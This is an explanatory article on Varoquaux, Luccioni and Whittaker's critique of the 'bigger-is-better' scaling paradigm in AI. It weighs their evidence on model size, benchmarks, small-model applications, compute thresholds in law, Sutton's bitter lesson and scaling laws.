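# Questioning "bigger is better": Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker's critique of AI scaling

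## What the paper argues and the assumption it disputes

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2025), a research paper by Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker, criticizes the pursuit of scale in artificial intelligence. Scale is the size of an AI system, measured by how many parameters it has, how much data its developers train it on, or how much computation they use on it. The paper uses "bigger-is-better paradigm" to mean the assumption that larger systems are more capable and more valuable, together with the research norms that rest on that assumption. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker think the assumption is poorly supported, and that it harms the field and the wider public by using up energy and money, causing other research to be neglected, and concentrating power.

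Varoquaux studies machine learning on tables and health data at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. Luccioni measures how much energy AI systems use and works at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Whittaker, of the messaging service Signal and the University of Western Australia, has long written about the power of technology companies. The paper's comparison of methods for tables comes from earlier research by Varoquaux, and its energy figures for single queries come from earlier research by Luccioni.

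Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker posted a first version of the paper in September 2024 and a revised one in March 2025. They published it in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, in Athens. The revision changed some of the claims slightly. In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that AI's demand for computation grows faster than its performance. In the later abstract, they added "despite efficiency improvements", conceding that the improvements are real but denying that they are enough.

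### Parameters, data and compute

AlexNet, an image-recognition program, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It was a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are called parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million.

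Training sets the parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. It went through the whole set about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and were originally developed for video games.

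Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers and adding up the products takes about 2,000 FLOP. The largest AI models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train.

Inference is the use of a model after training, such as when a chatbot answers a question. For each new photograph, AlexNet averaged its predictions from ten overlapping patches of the image. Developers pay for a training run once, but they pay for inference every time somebody uses the model.

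A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers compare models. AlexNet's benchmark was an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the model's five best guesses.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes two stages in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns tasks such as solving science problems or writing code. Developers can spend compute on either stage, so they can scale up a system without adding parameters. Varoquaux and colleagues count all of this as scale, though their comparisons often express a model's size as memory. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter,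 a model with 11 million parameters takes up 22 megabytes.

### How scale became a norm

Varoquaux and colleagues trace the present paradigm to AlexNet. Neural networks were decades old by 2012, but Krizhevsky and colleagues in Toronto combined a large one with GPUs and a dataset that was big for its time. The result won the ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The group wrote that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

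Their own figures give that lesson some support. A single network reached an error of 18.2%. Averaging five similar networks brought it down to 16.4%, and adding two more, which had first trained on 15 million images, brought it to the winning 15.3%. Each step took more computation, and the last also used more data.

But AlexNet needed more than scale. The group had to invent or adopt several techniques before a network of that size would work. They used a simpler formula for the output of each artificial neuron, which let a small test network reach a given error in a sixth of the training steps. They also altered the training images at random and switched off half the neurons in some layers at each step, both to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Without the altered images, they reported, they would have had to use a much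 smaller network. AlexNet's performance depended on both these techniques and its size. When the group looked back some years later, they credited the further fall in error up to 2015 to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances".

Varoquaux and colleagues note the irony that the field took a lesson about size from AlexNet, which was a large gain in efficiency. Two GPUs used by graduate students outperformed systems that had needed tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" reinforced that lesson by arguing that methods exploiting growing computation win in the long run, and generative AI, which produces text and images, carried it much further. In 2013, a gaming console could do the computation needed to train a leading model in about a day. By 2020, training one took more computation than the world's largest supercomputer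 could do in a day.

### The self-reinforcing loop

Varoquaux and colleagues offer an explanation for why the assumption that bigger is better, which began with one striking result, persisted when it might have faded as researchers tried other things. In their account, each step makes the next more likely.

A handful of benchmarks define the "state of the art", and beating it helps researchers win paper awards, funding and tenure. Scaling up has been a dependable way to raise benchmark scores, so ambitious researchers do it. Large experiments then become the normal standard of evidence, and the anonymous reviewers who decide which papers a conference accepts begin to ask for them. Researchers should also repeat an experiment many times, for instance to choose the training settings, and every repetition costs more when the model is large. Most university laboratories cannot pay for this, so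 they turn to companies for access to computers. Those companies profit from a field in which researchers need scale to compete.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. For the claim about reviewers, Varoquaux and colleagues quote a single review, of a paper on calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The reviewer wondered whether the problem "would vanish as the data and model become larger" and asked for a demonstration. That is a fair scientific question, since a problem that disappears with size may need no other solution, but answering it is expensive, and the researchers under review would have to pay. One example shows that reviewers make such requests. Varoquaux and colleagues do not provide the count of reviews needed to show how often this happens or whether papers fail because of it. They nonetheless address this step directly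 by proposing that reviewers should not require additional experiments that cost more than those already in the paper.

The loop does harm only if benchmark scores overstate the value of size, so that researchers chase gains users would not notice. Someone who believes in scaling could accept every step of the loop and see nothing wrong with it, because a field should reward larger models if they really are better. Varoquaux and colleagues believe the scores do overstate the value of size, so much of their case depends on what benchmarks measure.

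A month before their first version appeared, *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) described a similar loop, in which benchmarks, financial incentives and exaggerated research claims together keep AI research on a narrow path. It is more cautious about scale, concluding that nobody has proved it is "universally the correct approach". The diagnosis is more plausible because two groups reached much the same one, but neither group measured the loop.

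### Thresholds in law

Outside research, the same assumption shapes news reporting and, according to Varoquaux and colleagues, regulation. They name President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the European Union's AI Act. Under *Article 51* of the Act (July 2026 text, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as John Bailey reports in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

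Varoquaux and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that such thresholds assume larger models are more powerful and more dangerous. The European rule uses compute as a first filter. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, and it must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware require it.

Their doubt about compute as a measure of capability has gained support from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 4 December 2026, he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP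 could miss capable models. His remarks offer much weaker support for small models, because he still called compute an important foundation of AI development, and the threshold Anthropic proposes instead, 10²⁵ FLOP, is still an enormous amount of calculation.

### The thesis and its limits

The abstract of the published paper states the two assumptions that Varoquaux and colleagues set out to refute:

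1. "that performance improvements are driven by increased scale";
2. "that all interesting problems addressed by AI require large-scale models".

Readers often summarize the denial of both assumptions as "scale is neither necessary nor sufficient", a handy slogan that does not quite match either one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) gives a careful version, saying that greater size does not by itself explain why models have improved and that not every useful application needs it.

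If scale is not sufficient, a developer can enlarge a system and see no improvement, and one clear case would establish that. The assumption about progress is a different kind of claim, because "driven by" concerns the causes of past improvements. (The 2024 version had "a product of", which is even vaguer.) Somebody who denies it might mean that scale did not produce the improvements alone, did not produce most of them, or contributed nothing. The text clearly supports the first reading, since Varoquaux and colleagues describe scale as one of many factors, alongside the choice of architecture and the training method. It rules out the third, since they write that pursuing scale "has helped improve the performance" of models on many benchmarks.

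The remaining claim is that scale produced most of the progress, which many of its advocates believe. Settling it would require estimating how much of the gains came from size and how much from method, which Varoquaux and colleagues do not attempt. Showing that scale alone is insufficient would not settle it either. AlexNet, for example, would have failed without its new techniques, but its size may still account for most of its lead.

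The second assumption, that all interesting problems need large models, is too strong, because a single interesting problem that a small model solves well is enough to refute it. Varoquaux and colleagues offer several possible examples, from predictions based on health records to household robots. An opponent could accept them all and still argue that the most valuable problems, such as building a general assistant that can reason and write code, need large models. The disagreement would then be about which problems matter, which benchmarks can't settle.

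In the introduction, Varoquaux and colleagues argue "not that scale isn't useful, in some cases", but that the field focuses too much on scale and values other research too little. This is a claim about how to divide attention and money, and it does not follow from the failure of the two assumptions, because scale could be one factor among many and still be the best use of the next dollar. To support this claim, they need to show that scaling has drawbacks its advocates leave out, or that the neglected research would be worth the effort.

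Their wording is not always so measured. The abstract uses the word "refute", but the outline of the argument claims only that scale correlates poorly with performance "in certain contexts" and that its benefits "tend to saturate", or level off, as models grow. The conclusion then calls it "imperative" to stop letting scale guide the field. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the critique in support of the view that equating size with quality is "fundamentally flawed". That is a stronger claim than the critique supports, since it grants that scale is useful.

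The costs come under three headings, though the abstract and the body of the paper do not list the same three. In the abstract they are:

- an unsustainable path, because the demand for compute grows faster than performance;
- a focus on certain problems at the expense of others, such as health, education and the climate;
- a concentration of power, which leaves decisions about AI to a few actors.

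In the body, the second heading instead covers the harm from gathering ever more data, including surveillance and datasets too large for anyone to inspect. The paper discusses the neglect of other problems partly where it covers what scale can solve and partly under the third heading, "Narrow field, few players".

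## Whether larger models perform better

Varoquaux and colleagues accept that larger models have raised scores on many benchmarks, but they argue that the gains level off at a size that depends on the task and is small for many tasks. Their main evidence is six plots, five showing models' scores against the memory the models take up and one showing scores against training time.

### Six plots of score against size

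| Task | Source of the scores | Measure of scale | Size they consider adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining organs in CT scans | FLARE23 challenge | Average GPU memory | 1 GB |
| Drawing boxes around objects in photographs | COCO | Memory, inferred from parameters | 0.7 GB |
| Labeling every pixel of a scene | ADE20K | Memory, inferred from parameters | Up to 3 GB |
| Predicting a column of a table | Benchmark by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux | Training time | None given |
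| Text embedding (turning text into numbers that reflect its meaning) | Massive Text Embedding Benchmark | Model size in memory | 1.3 GB |
| Language understanding | Open LLM Leaderboard | Memory, inferred from parameters | More than 20 GB |

Few benchmarks report any measure of scale, so Varoquaux and colleagues had to construct one. For three of the plots, they calculated each model's size from its parameter count, assuming two bytes per parameter. The 21.5 GB label on the language plot therefore corresponds to 10.75 billion parameters. Their text mistakenly describes a model with "hundreds of billions of parameters" as needing more than 20 GB. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters would need 400 GB.

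They then fitted a cubic polynomial to the 75th percentile of the scores, so that about a quarter of the models at any given size lie above the curve. They wanted to follow the best models but had too few data points to estimate the very top reliably. They measured the curve's uncertainty by refitting it to random resamples of the data.

A cubic curve fitted to the 75th percentile is a reasonable way to summarize a scatter of points, but it is weakest at the largest sizes, which matter most to the argument. A cubic can't stay flat, because past its last bend it must keep rising or falling, so whether it looks flat at the right-hand edge can depend on a handful of large models. The 75th percentile also passes below the leading models, which are the ones advocates of scale have in mind.

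Scores with a maximum must eventually flatten, however much size helps. A rise from 90% to 95% looks small on a plot but halves the errors. This ceiling matters most for organ segmentation, where scores reach about 90. It explains less of the flattening in object detection and language understanding, where the curves start to flatten well below 100, although mislabeled test items can lower the real ceiling.

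The larger problem is that the models in each plot differ in much more than size. They come from different years and different teams, with different architectures and training data. The plots overstate the benefit of size if newer models are both larger and better trained, and understate it if developers put their best methods into small models. The plots are good evidence that size is one factor among several, and Varoquaux and colleagues add that scores on the language leaderboard vary as much among models of similar size as between sizes. But the plots don't show how a model's performance would change if only its size increased.

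Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026), in *When Bigger is Worse*, came closer to testing that. They trained five versions of one object detector, with between 2.6 million and 57 million parameters, to find rooftop solar panels in images of Madagascar. They also varied the resolution and the number of training images, from 897 to 8,977, and ran every combination three times. The smallest version was more accurate than three of the four larger ones, and the gap between it and the most accurate version was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

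Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi attribute this to a shortage of data. By a rule of thumb from research on scaling, the smallest detector had roughly enough training data for its size, and the largest had about a twentieth of what it needed. Somebody who believes in scaling could accept this explanation, since scaling means adding data as well as parameters. They also used the same training settings for all five sizes, which may have suited some better than others. Still, sharper images helped more than a bigger model did, and that lesson holds for anyone who has a few thousand images and no prospect of more.

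### Tables

The plot for tabular data supports the paper's strongest claim about method, that tree-based methods predict better than neural networks and train much faster. A decision tree sorts the rows of a table with a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60. XGBoost, a popular tree-based program, adds up the predictions of many such trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Varoquaux and colleagues attribute its success to how well the method suits data arranged in columns.

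Neural networks have since caught up and probably moved ahead. TabPFN and TabICL are networks pretrained on many artificial tables. Given a real table, they take the labeled rows as part of their input and predict the missing labels with no further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabICL with XGBoost on 24 datasets. TabICL led narrowly, with an average score of 0.888 to XGBoost's 0.862 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.001 to 0.048). TabICL also held up better when the researchers tampered with the data in eight different ways, staying ahead in seven cases and tying in the eighth. The comparison covers only one tree-based program and does not address speed, but the claim that trees predict better on tables no longer holds as a general rule.

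Varoquaux helped to overturn it with *TabICL* (2025), written with Qu, Holzmüller and Le Morvan, and its successor, *TabICLv2* (2026), which he also co-wrote. *TabICL* credits Léo Grinsztajn, who led the 2022 comparison in which trees performed best, with suggesting a tree-based component for the process that generates the artificial tables. So some knowledge of what trees do well went into the network's training. The network's success counts against the specific advice to prefer trees. It fits the broader claim that progress depends on choosing the right method, though pretraining also uses compute.

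### Applications that small models handle well

Varoquaux and colleagues next turn to published applications, to show that useful work often needs little scale:

- **Epilepsy surgery.** Eriksson and colleagues tried to predict whether patients would still have seizures after an operation. Logistic regression, which weighs up the patient's characteristics in a single formula, did as well as boosted trees and deep learning (neural networks with many layers).
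- **Hospital records.** Rajkomar and colleagues reported good predictions from deep learning in 2018, but their appendices show logistic regression matching it. Yèche and colleagues later built a benchmark from intensive-care records, and deep learning did worse than simpler methods.
- **Student modeling.** Ding and Larson studied programs that estimate what a student has learned from a sequence of answers. Encoding the sequence with random numbers worked better than deep or Bayesian models that researchers had optimized for the purpose.
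- **Household robots.** Fu, Zhao and Finn built a robot that learned chores such as serving dishes from people who steered it through them. Its vision network was ResNet18, a 2016 design with 11 million parameters.

These cases refute the assumption that *all* interesting problems need large models, but they are weaker evidence about how many problems do not. Varoquaux and colleagues chose the examples without a systematic search, and two of the four concern medicine, where data is scarce and a large network easily overfits. The medical and student studies also compared simple models with networks trained for the same narrow task. None of these studies tested a large pretrained model of the kind that now dominates the field, which has already learned from other data and so might cope better with a small dataset. The robot study did not include a larger model for comparison, so it shows that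 a small vision network was sufficient, but a larger one might still have done better.

A better argument for small models is that many applications are limited by problems that larger models don't solve. A doctor deciding whether to operate needs to know how far to trust a predicted risk, and a more accurate ranking of patients doesn't provide that information. Varoquaux and colleagues list calibration, causal reasoning and interpretability among the problems that remain unsolved at any model size. They also cite Booking.com's finding that, beyond a certain point, better model performance brought the company no additional value.

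### How often a smaller model wins

Since the critique appeared, several groups have counted how often small models beat large ones. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from four families. The models ranged from about 1 billion to more than 200 billion parameters. Each answered 29,386 benchmark questions, divided into subtasks such as organic chemistry and jigsaw assembly. They compared every pair of models within a family on each subtask with at least 20 questions, and recorded a reversal when the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly.

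They found 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. When the larger model was at least twice the size of the smaller one, they found 326 in 9,768 (3.3%). When they compared only the smallest and largest models in a family, they found 9 in 666. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of all comparisons. Some of the reversals are probably due to chance, since only 133 of the 375 pass the usual test of statistical significance, even before correcting for the thousands of tests.

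In other cases, the smaller model won by too much to dismiss. On the jigsaw subtask, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%. The larger one activates only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is debatable which of the two is bigger. But a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses all of its parameters also scored 22 percentage points below the 4-billion-parameter model.

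*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared language models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of 70 billion or more. The smaller models did better on 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%) and the larger ones on 715 (48.1%). Hakim then retested seven models on the 115 problems, asking for brief answers. The small models' lead shrank from 44.2 percentage points to 14.8, mostly because the large models improved. On the school mathematics and science problems, the large models overtook the small ones. Much of the large models' original deficit therefore came from long-winded answers rather than lack of ability.

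Saxena and colleagues had partial success with the opposite remedy. They had first told their models to answer directly. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, only 96 of the 375 reversals remained. In both studies, much of the small models' advantage depended on how the researchers worded the prompt.

Size still leaves much of the difference in performance between models unexplained. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on 3,076 medical questions. The larger model scored higher in nearly every pair, by 8.7 percentage points on average. Yet two of the smaller models differed by 24.4 points, more than the gap within any pair. A hospital that can run only small models would do better to choose carefully among them than to worry about the large ones. These results are close to what Varoquaux and colleagues observed on the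 language leaderboard, and they are better evidence than that plot because they compare models from the same provider.

Specialized training can produce much bigger gaps. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters trained to write scripts for speeding up GPU programs. On tasks that involved improving an existing program, 59% of its results were correct and at least twice as fast as the original, compared with 17% for GPT-6 Astra, the best general model on this measure. The result supports the case for purpose-built systems, but it does not show that being small was an advantage, since a larger model with the same training might have done better still.

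A result from October 2026 attracted more attention. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), a report for the French outlet Numerama, suggested that LeCun might have proof that size does not determine a language model's quality. In the research behind the report, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) studied the narrower question of whether text models and image models organize the world in the same way. For a set of captioned images, they checked whether the captions that a text model places close together belong to images that a vision model also places close together.

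Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene, rather than to predict the next piece of a text, which is how chatbots learn. Their model had 109 million parameters and reached an alignment score of 0.184, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154. Their method also needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-word prediction to reach the same alignment on the same texts.

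This large gain came from a better training method, which supports the claim that scale is not the only route to progress. But a text model that aligns well with a vision model can't necessarily answer a question or write a program. Balestriero and LeCun's system also relied on a large amount of data, even though it had few parameters. A still smaller model of theirs scored 0.034 when they trained it on a modest set of captions and 0.125 when they used text from 50 million web images.

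Some of the strength of small models may also come from large ones. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* notes that improvements in capability have still depended on those teachers. If so, the field as a whole still needs large models, even though individual users can often do without them.

### Benchmarks and frontier mathematics

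Varoquaux and colleagues also argue that benchmarks exaggerate the benefits of size. Researchers designed most benchmarks to compare methods with one another, and a high score does not show that a model suits a particular purpose. The usual metrics measure accuracy but not robustness or efficiency. Test questions also turn up in training data, a problem known as contamination, and outsiders often can't check for it because companies keep their data private. Even without contamination, models can reach the right answers through shortcuts instead of the reasoning a test is supposed to measure.

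These criticisms of benchmarks are fair, and contamination may well favor large models, which see more data. But they also apply to the paper's own evidence. Five of its six plots show models leveling off on such benchmarks, and if scores are a poor guide to usefulness, a large model might keep getting more useful after its score has stopped rising. Varoquaux and colleagues can argue without contradiction that nobody has shown large models to be worth their cost, but it is harder for them to use the same scores to show that the benefits of scale run out.

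Mathematical research avoids several of these problems, because a model can't have memorized the answer to an open question and a computer can check the proof. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. This covers two of the four statements in the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem, while the case without a force remains open. According to the Indian framework, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), and checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours. Nobody has reported a comparable proof from a small model.

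This is strong evidence that scale can produce something valuable that benchmark scores do not capture. It is less clear which kind of scale mattered, because much of the effort went into inference and no one has published a trial of the same problem with as many agents running a smaller model. The method also mattered. About 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, in about 50 hours, which is less than 1% of the agent-hours of the main run. According to the framework, human insight helped by narrowing the search.

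The result casts doubt on Varoquaux and colleagues' description of general intelligence as an "ill-defined, illusory, and unattainable goal". A proof about fluids does not establish general intelligence, and they are right that the term lacks an agreed definition. But that makes "unattainable" harder to defend, since nobody can show that a goal is out of reach without first defining it. Their only argument for the word is that benchmarks are flawed, which affects how well people can measure progress, not how far it can go. Systems that settle famous open problems make the claim unlikely to be true, and the rest of the critique does not depend on it.

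### What the field should reward instead

Varoquaux and colleagues' proposals are more modest than their rhetoric. They ask researchers to compare every large system with simpler baselines and to report the compute, energy and memory it uses in training and inference. They think measuring this takes little extra work, since free tools such as Code Carbon already do it. They also ask reviewers not to demand more expensive experiments, and say researchers should get credit for solving problems that only small models have, because the solutions save other people the cost of a large model.

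To make efficiency visible, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker suggest presenting the state of the art as a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both performance and resources. Among the solar-panel detectors, the smallest (5.1 megabytes) and the most accurate (18.1 megabytes) are both on the frontier, because choosing between them means trading a little accuracy against memory. The largest, at 108.6 megabytes, is not on it, because it is less accurate than either. An ordinary leaderboard draws attention only to the winner, but on a frontier a team can also make progress by matching an existing score with fewer resources.

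*Green AI* (2019), by Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, had already made much of this case. It urged researchers to report how much computation they used and to judge success by efficiency as well as accuracy. It called the practice of using ever more computation to improve accuracy "Red AI".

*A Frugal AI Framework for India*, which the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published in November 2026, takes up the newer proposals and reproduces the Pareto diagram. It classes the Navier–Stokes proof as "resource-intensive progress", the kind that already gets plenty of attention. A Pareto frontier shows the available trade-offs but not which to accept, so the framework also tells public bodies how to choose. They should first define what the task requires, with a safety margin, and ask whether it needs AI at all, then choose the smallest model that meets the requirement.

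## How the argument differs from the bitter lesson and scaling laws

Advocates of scaling rely largely on "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's essay about the history of AI, and on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its parameter count, amount of training data or compute, and are fitted to training runs. Neither amounts to quite what the bigger-is-better paradigm assumes, so someone can accept both and still agree with much of Varoquaux and colleagues' critique.

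### Sutton's comparison and his explanation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. He supports this with four examples from the field's history.

The chess program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode what people understand about the game. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical programs beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract but did much less computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation.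 Early vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, whereas modern networks learn which features to detect. Sutton notes that these networks keep only a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image.

Sutton argues that in each case, building human knowledge into a system helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach based on search and learning. The two approaches need not conflict, he says, but in practice they compete for researchers' time, and built-in knowledge tends to make a method worse at using extra computation.

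Sutton writes that the "ultimate reason" one kind of method outperforms the other is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers who plan around today's computers will favor built-in knowledge, but a few years later they will have far more computation than they planned for. This explanation could be wrong even if his comparison of the methods is right.

The bitter lesson is about which methods keep improving as computation grows, so neither part of it implies that a larger model is always better. Its four historical examples also don't prove a general rule. Two of them are games, where a program can generate unlimited practice for itself. *So far, bigger and bigger language models have proven more and more capable* argues that self-play suits Go because the game is completely self-contained, and that few other domains will benefit as much.

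### Cheaper computation or bigger budgets

In the revised version of their paper, Varoquaux and colleagues dispute Sutton's explanation of the bitter lesson. They call the lesson "partly incorrect" because computation has not only become cheaper, but spending on it has also risen. In the matching passage of the 2024 version, they report Sutton's view without calling it incorrect.

Varoquaux and colleagues estimated how fast notable (highly cited) models grew between 2018 and 2024. The average model's parameter count grew by a factor of 3.2 a year. Large models, at the 95th percentile, grew by a factor of 4.8 a year, doubling every 5.3 months. At that rate they become 110 times larger in three years, while the price of a gigabyte of memory had barely changed in a decade. Developers often don't report a model's size or cost, so Varoquaux and colleagues filled in missing values in their trend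 plots from the reported ones.

Parameter count is only a proxy for spending, and training compute is a closer one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, or about two doublings. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, which is half a doubling a year. If the price of computation falls at a similar pace, cheaper computation explains about a quarter of those doublings and larger budgets most of the rest.

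Compute has kept growing since. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, gives estimates because the companies don't publish the details. Training GPT-4 in 2023 took an estimated 2.1×10²⁵ operations, and training GPT-6 Astra in 2026 took almost 10²⁷, nearly 50 times as many. This implies that compute grew three to four times a year, much slower than during the millionfold increase from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-4, but still much faster than Moore's law.

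The reply is therefore right about the past decade. It is less convincing over the 70 years that Sutton had in mind, because budgets can't grow this fast for long. A budget that doubles every eight months grows about 33,000-fold in ten years, which would turn a $100 million training run into one costing over $3 trillion. Long before then, growth in compute would have to slow to the pace at which computation gets cheaper.

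A method that outperforms others by making good use of extra computation will do so whether the computation became cheap or somebody paid more for it. But almost everyone can eventually afford the method if costs fall, while only the richest organizations can if budgets rise.

To refute the comparison, Varoquaux and colleagues would need cases in which methods with built-in knowledge stay ahead as computation grows. Their best candidate was the success of tree-based methods on tabular data, but pretrained networks have since caught up. That looks like a small example of Sutton's pattern, although the researchers who built those networks also used some knowledge of decision trees.

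Sutton and his critics also advise people in different positions. A hospital with a few thousand scans has to choose a method this year, and Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. A researcher planning the next 20 years of the field has more reason to follow his advice.

### Sutton on language models

Sutton now criticizes the systems that people most often defend with his essay. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel told him that people use the lesson to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

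Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that this is possible in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. When Patel pointed to models that had learned to solve olympiad problems, Sutton said mathematics is closer to planning with known rules than to learning how the world works. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute him, though they make his exception for mathematics a very large one.

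In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He said they allowed enormous scaling, but their dependence on the internet will eventually hold them back because it is finite. He rejected training on synthetic data, which programs generate, as "a big mistake". He also corrected a common reading of his essay, saying that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided the algorithms scale with computation.

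By then Sutton had founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him describing current deep-learning methods as "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab wants to build an agent that keeps learning while it runs and uses about 20 watts, as much power as a human brain.

Varoquaux and colleagues could welcome the complaint about inefficiency, but they favor methods suited to a particular purpose and kind of data, while Sutton wants researchers to build in less and let the system discover more. The 20-watt system he is aiming for would also be large, with a trillion parameters. Javed conceded to Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology. Sutton, who is still counting on cheaper computation, answered that computers would improve a hundredfold in ten years.

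According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, Richard Sutton told a conference in July that researchers could not yet put his proposed alternative into practice, and that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is more precise than the bitter lesson. For language models, a widely used form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

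- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.
- E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A and B set the size of the two reducible errors, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those errors shrink.

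Diminishing returns follow from the exponents. To halve the error A/Nᵃ, a developer must multiply the number of parameters, N, by 2^(1/a). That is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, when a is 0.1, and 2²⁰, or about a million, when a is 0.05.

*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) argues from exponents of this size that scaling is unsustainable. But those exponents come from a simpler formula with no E, which treats the whole loss as reducible. When researchers estimate E separately, the exponents rise to about a third. Halving the reducible error then takes about 8 times the parameters and 8 times the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it increases about 64 times, which is expensive but far less than a million times.

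Succi and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a model's total loss barely changes as it approaches the floor set by E. If E is 1.9 and a model's loss is 2.2, halving the reducible error lowers the loss to 2.05, a fall of only 7%. Their arithmetic is sound, but no model can remove E, so the reducible error is a better measure of the progress still possible.

Even a factor of 64 is large. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute for one noticeable jump. By the formula, each step would roughly halve the reducible error if the developers divided the compute well between parameters and data.

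The scaling laws thus already predict the diminishing returns that Varoquaux and colleagues describe. The disagreement is over whether the next reduction in loss is worth the resources it requires, and the formula can't settle that because it doesn't show what a lower loss allows a model to do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate the claim that error falls predictably with compute from the claim that new abilities emerge as it falls. They consider only the first falsifiable, since advocates of the second don't predict which abilities will appear, or when.

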